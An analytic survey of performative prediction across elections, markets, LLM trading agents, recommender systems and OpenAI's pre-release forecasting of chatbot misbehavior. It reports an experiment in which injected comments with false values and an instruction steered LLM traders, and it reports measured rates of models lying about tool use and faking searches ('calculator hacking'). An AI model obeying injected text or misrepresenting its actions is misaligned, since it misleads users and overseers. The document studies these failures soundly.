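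Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in an article on election forecasts from the same year, showed that this regress can have an end. Take a candidate who would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% costs the candidate 0.2 points. If $P$ is the published forecast, the actual share $p$ is

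$$p = R(P) = 60 - 0.2\,(P - 50)$$

| Published forecast | Actual share | Forecast minus actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | −10 |
| 60% | 58% | +2 |
| 58% | 58.4% | −0.4 |
| 58.3% | 58.3% | 0 |

The forecast of 60% would have been right if the forecaster had kept it secret, but publishing it changes how people act, so the outcome is no longer 60%. A published forecast of 58.3% is right because people's reaction to it brings the outcome to 58.3%.

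The same argument works for any continuous curve $R$. Draw the curve on a graph together with the diagonal line on which the actual share equals the forecast. At a forecast of 0%, the curve can't be below the diagonal, because a share of the vote can't be negative. At 100%, it can't be above the diagonal. A continuous curve that runs from one side to the other has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and it corresponds to a stable model in performative prediction. (Grunberg and Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's theorem, which extends the argument to several quantities at once.)

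The proof requires a continuous curve, so it doesn't cover abrupt reactions like the cutoff example of Perdomo and colleagues, in which every fixed forecast is badly wrong. A correct forecast may also not exist in more complicated economies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that this can happen in markets under uncertainty unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

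In other cases, more than one forecast could be correct. If depositors withdraw their money whenever they expect others to, either a forecast of calm or a forecast of a bank run could come true, and the forecaster's choice between them may decide which outcome occurs.

The more serious limitation is that a forecaster can't find the fixed point without knowing the curve. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the voters in the example pay attention to it, each point lowers the candidate's share by 0.1 points instead of 0.2, and the correct forecast becomes 59.1%. A forecaster could learn the 60% from records of elections without published forecasts, but not the slope.

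Palacio-Vera's own model gives a more hopeful result. A correct public forecast can exist even when the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it, if enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do and everyone revises their expectations after each mistake. Drivers who avoid the road they expect to be busy are one example of such people. This revision takes time, so the result is more useful for predicting where a system settles than what happens in the first weeks after a release.

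A trading agent doesn't publish forecasts, but its orders can have the same effect if other traders infer its forecast from them.

### The Lucas critique

Governments have a similar problem when they use models of past behavior to choose policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that these models estimate how people behaved under the old policy. That behavior depended partly on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships the forecast relies on.

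One of Lucas's cases was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version, everyone expects 2% inflation, and unemployment falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. Unemployment was therefore a full point lower in past years with 4% inflation. A government that relies on this pattern might aim for 4% every year. But once people expect 4%, none of the inflation is unexpected, and unemployment returns to its earlier level.

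A simulated market has the same weakness if its traders are modeled on old records, because they react to heavy buying as people did before the agent existed. Lucas's remedy is to model what people want and know, then work out how they would behave under each policy. A market simulator built this way would include traders who learn or who choose their strategies in response to the agent. Its forecast would then depend on assumptions about how traders learn, and developers usually have much less data on learning than on trading.

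The Lucas critique shows that other participants may change their rules, but it does not quantify the change. Traders have little reason to revise their beliefs or rules when an agent buys a few hundred shares, so the critique matters most for agents whose actions have large effects or follow an obvious pattern.

### Counting market aftershocks

Physicists have tried to measure feedback in markets with the Hawkes model, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It assumes that events such as price changes occur at the rate

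$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i)$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news, $t_i$ is the time of each earlier event, and $\phi$ is the temporary increase in the rate that follows it. The area under $\phi$ is the branching ratio $n$, the average number of events that one event directly triggers. If $n$ is 0.7, 30 outside events trigger 21 more, which trigger about 15 more, and so on up to a total of $30/(1-0.7) = 100$, so 70% of all events are reactions to earlier ones. At $n = 1$, the chain no longer shrinks on average.

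Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, applied the model to price changes in S&P 500 futures. They found that $n$ rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onward, which suggested that automated trading had made the market more reflexive. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, studied the same contract and found that $n$ had been close to 1 throughout. They allowed an event to have effects for days, while Filimonov and Sornette had looked only for effects within minutes. If traders reacted faster over the years, more of their reactions would fall within those minutes, and the short-term estimate would rise even if total feedback stayed the same.

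Later studies cast doubt on the estimates near 1. Filimonov and Sornette replied in 2015 that when a model assumes a constant flow of outside events, a mixture of quiet and busy periods can produce the same estimate as a long chain reaction. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) let the outside rate vary over time and rejected the hypothesis that the markets they studied were at the limit.

Even a precise value of $n$ would not distinguish reflexivity from impact, because $n$ can rise when nobody has learned anything. For example, it rises when a dealer adjusts the price after every trade by a fixed formula, or when an investor splits a large purchase into 100 small orders.

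### What happens to a published signal

Research on stock returns gives more direct evidence of learning. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 characteristics of companies and their shares, such as recent price rises, that published studies had found to predict returns. For each predictor, they calculated the return on a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and bets against the fifth with the lowest.

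| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample of the original study | 0.58% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% |

(The estimated declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from what the averages imply.)

The period before publication helps to separate overfitting from learning. A pattern that was only an accident of the original data should fail as soon as new data arrive, even before publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that overfitting can explain. The true figure may be lower, because some traders probably learned of the predictors before publication, which came on average almost five years after the sample ended. The remaining 32 percentage points are then a lower bound on the effect of investors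 learning from the research.

Other changes after publication fit this explanation. Trading in the affected stocks increased, and short sellers moved toward the stocks the research had identified as overpriced. Returns fell less when the stocks were expensive or risky to trade.

Publication dates aren't random, however, and trading became cheaper over these decades. When McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month to remove such trends, the declines were 31% and 53%. The difference fell from 32 percentage points to about 22, which is still substantial.

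The difference also combines reflexivity, in which investors who read the research adopt a new rule, with market impact, in which their orders then move prices. The difference can't be used to isolate any single trader's contribution. If a small agent uses a published predictor, most of the decline is an outside change that would have happened without the agent. The decline becomes feedback only if the agent's own trades are large or reveal the predictor to others.

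A short trial can easily miss this kind of decline. For the first two years after publication, returns stayed at roughly their level just before it, and they began to fall further only in the third year.

### Many copies of one trader

The buyers of a commercial trading agent all start with the same strategy, so they don't have to discover it one by one. *Reflexivity unpacked*, an analysis of Soros's theory, argues that the theory largely ignores the role of shared mental models in market bubbles. With language models, thousands of accounts may run on the same model.

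Firms that buy their models from different suppliers may not avoid the problem. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) gives the example of two funds with different models that read similar prices and company filings and pursue similar goals. If both funds buy and sell the same assets at the same time, the difference between their models doesn't change their effect on the market.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and fair value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained and measured how closely the remaining parts agreed. Pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests agreed more. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference.

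Agreement limits the benefit of having many traders. If the unexplained part of each trader's action has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between traders is $\rho$, the variance of the average of $N$ traders is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't. Ross, So and colleagues estimated $\sigma^2$ at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Ten such traders therefore have a combined variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent.

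The statistics make the finding about ability look more certain than it is. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't independent. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which alone would lower their agreement with other models. And because the researchers removed only the response to the price gap, some of the agreement may be a sensible shared response to trends or analysts' opinions.

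In a second experiment, Ross, So and colleagues put copies of one model into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. The more language-model traders there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's fair value. The researchers then gave every copy eight comments per round with the false claim that the fair-value signal was 25 to 30% too high. With only language-model traders, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. It isn't surprising that the language-model traders followed the comments, because the comments also included an instruction to use the lower value.

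The models' rules stayed fixed, so this experiment measured the impact of a crowd, not reflexivity. It also can't stand in for a human market. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices in experimental markets of language models stayed near fundamental value, and the booms and crashes common among human subjects were rare. A developer who fills a simulator with language models may therefore get a market that is calmer than the real one.

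### Backtests and live results of language-model traders

Similar behavior appears on real stock data. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six language models through a total of 91 replays of the US stock market in 2020, 2022 and 2026. All five models that traded actively, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tended to buy the stocks with the most positive news and sell those that had fallen furthest below their highs for the year.

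In the 2020 replay, the agents held an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February and 14% at its low in March. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes this kind of simultaneous selling as a plausible risk. If such agents managed a large share of real money, their selling could push prices down further and cause more selling.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that language-model agents traded stocks and cryptocurrencies profitably in real time and often did better than simply holding the asset. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed agents built on 21 models for 50 trading days. Live tests like these prevent an agent from seeing future data, but nobody can repeat the same days to measure how much of a result was luck. In Wang's replays, two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while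 the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A single 50-day run is therefore weak evidence of skill.

Wang's replays found no evidence of stock-picking skill. After subtracting what each agent earned from exposure to the whole market and to common styles such as growth stocks, no run had a statistically significant return left. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in random stocks from the same sector.

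Many earlier backtests probably looked better than they should have. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies and found that none fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory of the test period or trading costs. Wang cites *Profit Mirage*, a study in which backtested returns vanished once the test went past the period the model knew about. This fits with the model remembering past prices, but Xu and colleagues point out that the market also changes between the two periods, so a fall in returns can't by itself prove memorization.

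### Leaked data or the agents' own trades

Wang measured two kinds of leak directly. The larger one came from matching news to prices by date alone, which lets a strategy trade at the four o'clock close on news that came out that evening. A simple rule that bought after good company news and bet against the stock after bad news earned 0.32% per trade this way. When it could trade only at the next opening price after publication, it lost 0.07%. (The language-model agents themselves gained nothing measurable from seeing the evening's news early, because their orders still filled at the next morning's price.)

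The other leak was the models' memory of their training data. Without any data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks had moved in 2022 with a rank correlation of 0.69 to the real moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Yet showing it the real company names didn't improve its forecasts. Across all the models, runs with real names returned only 1.3 percentage points more than runs with disguised ones, mostly because the agents in the real-name runs held more stock.

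The agents' own trading had a negligible effect in comparison. Each account had $100,000 and could hold up to ten stocks, so a typical order might be $10,000. The table applies the square-root law, with $Y = 0.5$ and a daily volatility of 2%, to a stock that trades $1 billion a day.

| Source of error | Effect on the return per trade |
| --- | --- |
| Evening news matched to the same day's close (Wang's simple rule) | 0.39 percentage points |
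| Price impact of one $10,000 order | 0.002 percentage points |
| Price impact of 10,000 copies placing that order on the same day | 0.21 percentage points |

When one small account has a disappointing live result, its own price impact is almost certainly not the cause. But if 10,000 copies make the same trade, their combined impact becomes comparable to a serious data leak, and no backtest of a single account would detect it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) makes the same point about firms, which can validate their own strategies correctly and still not know how many others are running similar ones.

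None of these live or replay studies measured how much of the gap between backtest and reality comes from the agents' collective trading. To measure this, researchers would need the combined orders of accounts that use similar models. *Penalize the Common Trade* likewise calls for data on actual holdings before anyone attributes correlated prices to AI.

The estimate in the last row also assumes that other traders don't learn. If the agent runs on a publicly available model, a competitor can give that model the same headlines, predict what the agent's copies will buy and buy it first. The copies would then pay more than the square-root law implies, because researchers estimated that law from orders that other traders mostly couldn't foresee.

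## Recommender systems that learn from the behavior they shaped

A recommender system selects a few products, songs or videos out of thousands to show each person, and the platform records which one the person chooses. The recommendations influence these choices, just as a trading agent's orders influence prices, but here developers also use the recorded choices to train and test the next version.

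Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that a log of user behavior collected under an old recommender mixes what people like with what the old system showed them. A song may have a million plays because it is unusually good, or because it spent a month at the top of everyone's screen.

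### Why the old system's favorites win the test

Developers commonly test a new recommender by hiding some of the logged choices, often 20%, training the recommender on the rest and checking how highly it ranks the hidden ones. This is a replay test, because nobody in the log sees the new system's recommendations. People rarely choose items they haven't seen, so many of the hidden choices are items the old system promoted. A new system can score well by promoting the same items, even if people would have preferred something else.

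For example, the film website MovieLens publishes its users' ratings for research. It recommends films by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. Chaney and colleagues therefore expect other collaborative filters to have an advantage on MovieLens data.

A few items can decide such a test. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) compared two models, BPR and WMF, on MovieLens data, using a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking. BPR scored higher overall, 0.373 to 0.369, but WMF scored higher when measured on 99% of the test ratings, 0.350 to 0.339. BPR's overall lead came from four very popular films, on which it scored 0.695 to WMF's 0.418. The score gives most credit for correct items near the top of the list, which is probably why four films could change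 the result. The two models performed similarly, so this case doesn't show that a bad model can beat a good one.

A better check requires people's ratings of items chosen at random rather than by a recommender. Jadidinejad and colleagues used two datasets with such ratings. In one, 5,400 Yahoo users had each rated ten random songs. In the other, 290 paid participants had each rated 16 random coats. The researchers trained 104 versions of various models on ordinary data and ranked them twice, once by the usual test and once by the random ratings. The rank correlation was 0.62 for songs but only 0.20 for coats. The usual test was therefore fairly informative for songs and nearly useless for coats, although the coat dataset is small.

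### Reweighting two videos

Suppose a home page has room for one video. The old system picks at random, showing video A on 90% of visits and video B on 10%. People who see A click on it 20% of the time, and people who see B click 30% of the time.

| Video | Times shown in 1,000 visits | Clicks | Share of all clicks | Clicks divided by chance of being shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 180 | 86% | 180 / 0.9 = 200 |
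| B | 100 | 30 | 14% | 30 / 0.1 = 300 |

The usual test favors a system that always recommends A, because 86% of the hidden clicks are on A. If the developer releases that system, the next log will contain only clicks on A, and the system will get a perfect score when tested on that log. The system is performatively stable, yet always showing B would bring 50% more clicks.

The standard correction is to divide each logged click by the probability that the old system showed that item. Each click on B then counts as ten, which makes up for the 90% of visits on which nobody could click on it. The last column gives the corrected totals, which are exactly the clicks that each video would get if the system always showed it. More generally, the estimated clicks per visit for a new system are

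$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{q_n}{p_n}\,c_n$$

where $N$ is the number of visits, $c_n$ is 1 if the person clicked and 0 otherwise, $p_n$ is the probability that the old system would show the item it did show on that visit, and $q_n$ is the same probability for the new system. For a system that shows each video half the time, the formula gives 0.25, or 250 clicks per 1,000 visits.

The correction becomes unreliable when the old system rarely showed an item. If B had appeared on only 1% of visits, the log would contain about three clicks on it, each counting as 100, so one click more or less would change the estimate of 300 by 100. If B had never appeared, the log would be consistent with any click rate for B, and no reweighting could narrow the range. This is common, because a system that always shows its highest-scoring items gives every other item zero probability of being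 shown.

Reweighting also fails if recommendations change people's later tastes. Suppose people who see B on every visit tire of it after a week, and their click rate falls from 30% to 15%. In the log, B appeared on only one visit in ten, so nobody had tired of it. The corrected estimate is still 300 clicks per 1,000 visits, but the released system would soon get only 150, fewer than A's 200. The error can also go the other way, if people come to like what they see often. In principle, the developer could correct for these changes by reweighting whole histories instead of single clicks, but this relies on people who happened to see B every time, and the old system shows someone B ten times in a row with a probability of $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion.

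On the song and coat data, Jadidinejad and colleagues found that reweighting raised the correlation with the random ratings only from 0.62 to 0.64 for songs and from 0.20 to 0.23 for coats. Neither improvement was statistically significant. The logs did not include the probabilities, so the researchers had to estimate them from each item's popularity and assume they were the same for everyone. A platform that randomizes some of its recommendations and records the probabilities should do better. Using the same rough estimates, the researchers also tried a cruder method. They scored the few most popular items separately from the rest and averaged the two scores, weighting each by its number of ratings. This raised the correlations to 0.71 for songs and 0.28 for coats.

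### A simulated community and one line of code

Chaney and colleagues simulated developers repeatedly retraining a recommender without any correction. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items arrived each round. Every user chose one item per round, based on how appealing it looked and how high it ranked on the recommended list. The tenth item on the list had to look about six times as appealing as the first to be chosen over it.

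They tested four common types of recommender, based on overall popularity, item attributes, friends' choices, or matrix factorization (a form of collaborative filtering). For comparison, they added a random recommender and an ideal one that was given everyone's true tastes. In one condition, each system trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it retrained after every round for 90 rounds.

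Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users who chose ten items each, with five in common, have an overlap of 5/15, or one third. They paired each user with the one whose profile in the recommender was most similar, and compared the pair's overlap with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

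After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference soon disappeared. With repeated retraining, every system except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did. The effect kept growing with further rounds, but users did not enjoy their choices more. Despite the paper's title, the evidence that users were worse off is weaker. Users who enjoyed their items less tended to overlap more with their partners, but this is only a correlation. The recommender might have modeled users with unusual tastes badly, which could have caused both problems.

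Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months replicating this simulation. At first they misread one detail and paired users by their true tastes instead of by their profiles in the recommender. The mistake affected one line among hundreds, but it reversed the conclusion for matrix factorization and the attribute-based system, which now made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

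Both definitions are reasonable, but they measure different things. A recommender gives similar lists to people with similar profiles, so pairing by profile selects people whose choices it has already made more similar. Pairing by true tastes selects people who should choose similar items, but a mediocre recommender may fail to show both of them those items. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, and every system except the random one still made them more alike than the ideal one did. That result doesn't depend on which definition is used, so it is more trustworthy.

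Winecoff and colleagues distinguish two uses of simulation. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated it with measurements from the real bay, and used it to predict the effects of a proposed dam. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, by contrast, shows that a single preference about neighbors is enough to produce segregated neighborhoods, though the model does not resemble any actual city.

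The simulation by Chaney and colleagues, like Schelling's model, shows what is possible. In it, repeated retraining is enough to make people's choices more alike, even if their tastes never change. It can't predict the size of the effect on a real platform, because nobody calibrated it to one. The replication shows that even a claim about what is possible needs checking under other reasonable definitions.

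### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Some disagreements between simulations come from using the same word for different outcomes. "Narrowing" can mean that each person's choices become less varied or that different people's choices become more alike. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, give an example with four people who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B instead, each person has more variety, but the group has less. Researchers call this the diversity paradox.

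*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found the paradox in a two-year simulation based on the purchases of 2,191 real Amazon customers, with the recommender retrained monthly. For each purchase, a simulated customer either followed a recommendation or chose independently, and the researchers varied the share of recommended purchases from 0 to 100%. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly over items and close to 1 if a few items get nearly all of them.

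When customers followed every recommendation instead of none, the purchases of individual customers became 11 to 35% less concentrated, depending on the recommender. Total sales became more concentrated with most recommenders, by up to 28%. The change in the average overlap between two customers' purchases varied even more, from a 110% rise with LightGCN to a 33% fall with NeuMF.

Four months later, the same group argued in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) that the gain in individual variety is an illusion. They ran eight recommenders for two simulated years on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm. At the end, Last.fm users who followed more recommendations again had more variety, while on Amazon the difference was small. But when the researchers tracked users over time, individual variety fell steadily under every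 recommender. They conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the simulation. The decline occurred at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows recommendations. The simulated users' own habits are a likely cause, because 80% of the items they considered when choosing independently were either popular with everyone or already among their own favorites. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing users with different adoption rates at the same point in time, and on Last.fm that comparison favors the recommender.

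The measure of individual variety is also questionable, because it covers only the items a person has consumed. Someone who splits their listening equally between two artists gets a perfect score, while someone who plays 50 artists but has a few favorites gets a worse one.

Neither study compared its simulated choices with real ones. The researchers took the number of purchases per person per day from real records of the same two years, so they could have checked whether the variety of real customers' purchases also declined. The 2025 paper's results show the same pattern as a field experiment at a retailer, but this supports only the direction of the effects.

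### Language models as shoppers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, used language models in place of human users. They compared two conventional recommenders, which score every item in the catalog, with two generative ones. A generative recommender represents each item as a short series of codes, from coarse to fine, and generates the codes of the items it recommends much as a language model generates words.

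The simulation had about 4,900 shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys. Each was a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B with a profile based on a real customer's purchases. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender showed every shopper five items, the shopper picked one, and the recommender retrained on the choices. The table gives the average overlap between two shoppers' recommendations in the last round, and the Gini coefficient for how unevenly the recommender displayed the toys.

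| Recommender | Type | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini for toys, first → last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SASRec | Conventional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 → 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 → 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 → 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally narrow people's recommendations less than conventional ones do. The results for office products fit this conclusion, but the results for toys are mixed. On toys, OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four recommenders, and both generative recommenders displayed products more unevenly than the conventional ones. However, their displays were already very uneven in the first round, so repeated retraining added little unevenness.

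Measures based on items can also miss narrowing inside a generative recommender. For office products, the ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last.

The shoppers had to pick one of the five items each time and couldn't search for something else, buy nothing or leave. This makes the feedback loop stronger than on a real shopping site. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once and did not calibrate the shoppers against real behavior, so they rightly warn against reading the results as estimates of real-world narrowing. Small differences, such as 0.050 versus 0.057, may be noise.

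### What field experiments have found

Experiments on real platforms confirm that recommendations change what people consume. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment in which recommending an item raised the chance that a person consumed it by about 0.6 percentage points more than just showing it did. This is a large relative increase, because the chance for other items was about 0.7%.

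Experiments have produced conflicting results on how recommenders affect variety. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analyzed a randomized experiment at a large North American retailer with 1.1 million users and 82,290 products. Compared with no recommendations, collaborative filtering concentrated total sales on fewer products. This could happen even when individual customers bought a wider variety, because similar customers discovered the same new products. Niche products sold more but lost market share because sales of popular products grew even more.

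Holtz and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, they showed podcast recommendations to 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there. One group got personalized recommendations, and the other got the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. Personalization increased podcast streams by 29%. It reduced the variety of categories per listener by 11.5% but increased the variety across listeners by 6%.

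The figure for individual listeners is not a clean causal estimate, because it includes only people who played at least one podcast. Personalization led more people to try podcasts, and these extra listeners averaged about 1.5 streams each. Someone who plays one or two podcasts can't cover many categories, so some of the drop may reflect an increase in light listeners.

The two experiments also had different control groups, which may explain much of the difference in their results on total variety. Spotify's control group saw lists of popular podcasts, which already concentrate listening on a few titles, while the retailer's control group saw no recommendations. In an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, described in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), the control group saw popular products and personalization again increased the variety of total sales, which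 fits this explanation.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports similar results from Netflix. It uses a model of viewers' choices, checked against a randomized experiment. The model estimates that Netflix's current system produces much more varied viewing than a list of popular titles would, and that replacing it with random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and add hardly any variety. A claim that recommenders narrow consumption should therefore specify the alternative they are being compared with.

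The evidence on political views is also divided. Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) cite one large study that found no short-term effect of filter bubbles on political attitudes and another in which chains of recommendations led to more extreme content. These findings are compatible, since people can see more extreme material without changing their minds. But the same paper also cites a field experiment on social media as evidence that algorithms can increase polarization, so differences in what researchers measured don't fully explain the disagreement.

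Personalization can also affect choices people make outside the recommendations. Holtz and colleagues found signs that it changed what people played from parts of the Spotify app that the experiment did not change. They cite a 2019 field experiment by Claussen and colleagues in which personalization reduced the variety of what each person consumed, including in sections of the website that were not personalized. This matters for reweighting because the old system may have influenced even the choices people made without a recommendation.

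None of these experiments shows that repeated retraining makes the effects grow, which is the central claim of the simulations. Spotify's recommendations stayed fixed throughout its two-week experiment, and the other experiments compared different kinds of recommendations, not different amounts of retraining. To test the claim, a platform could give two groups of users the same recommender, retrain it for one group on that group's choices, and leave it unchanged for the other. The groups would need separate copies, since a shared model would let one group's choices influence the other's recommendations. New items arrive every week, so the unchanged copy would need some way to include them without learning from people's choices.

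## Forecasting a language model by replaying recorded conversations

A chat log has the same weakness as a recommender's log, because the old system helped produce it. Users write their second message in response to the model's first reply, so conversations with one model don't show exactly what users would write to another. OpenAI still uses such logs to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model will misbehave, a method it calls Deployment Simulation, and it has checked some of these forecasts against the model's behavior after release.

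### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it. What remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
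3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind, have another language model, the grader, label every reply according to fixed instructions. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Deployment Simulation uses real inputs, but it is still a replay test because the new model's responses don't affect the conversation. Suppose a user asks the current model for the cheapest train to Vienna, gets a wrong price and writes "Are you sure?" The new model has to answer that question with the old model's mistake already in the conversation. It may check the fare, apologize or insist on the wrong price, and the grader labels what it does. But the user might never have asked the question if the new model had found the right fare at the start, and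 no user replies to the new model's answer.

Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate at which model $X$ misbehaves when it continues conversations recorded with model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be its real rate after release. The forecast uses $r(X \to Y)$ as an estimate of $r(X)$. In performative prediction terms, this means evaluating the new model $X$ on data from the old model $Y$.

A consistent grading mistake affects both the forecast and the outcome. Comparing the two therefore shows how well OpenAI can forecast the number of flagged replies, which may differ from the number of bad replies.

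Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, coding sessions, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The results therefore apply mainly to ordinary text chats.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test was on GPT-5.4 and covered 20 categories of misbehavior. Some were forbidden content, such as hate, and others were misaligned actions, such as lying about the use of a tool. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The test was therefore blind, though not strictly a prediction. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

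The baseline was OpenAI's standard test of forbidden content, a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases that both methods covered. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted it in 7 (54%).

This comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concern extremism, where no model broke the rules on any prompt and Williams and colleagues counted the tie as an error. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

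The forecast rates also look accurate at first. Across 60 combinations of category and model, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7.

But some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome. A simple forecast is that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give this forecast a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

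The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
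| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the real rate tripled, and nobody could have learned that from GPT-5.2's record. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as forecast, whereas repeating the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3.

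Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better overall than the old rates, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's own bias, which matters most when the real rate barely changes.

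This explanation doesn't give the developer a rule for when to trust a forecast. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in only five of them.

Comparing two simulations works better, because an error that affects both cancels out. GPT-5.2's real harassment rate was 56.0, but its simulated rate was 37.6 when it replayed its own conversations. Measured against that simulated rate, the forecast of 36.5 predicts almost no change, which is much closer to what happened than the large fall implied by the real rate. OpenAI now reports its forecasts this way. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, predicts a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content relative to a simulation of GPT-5.5.

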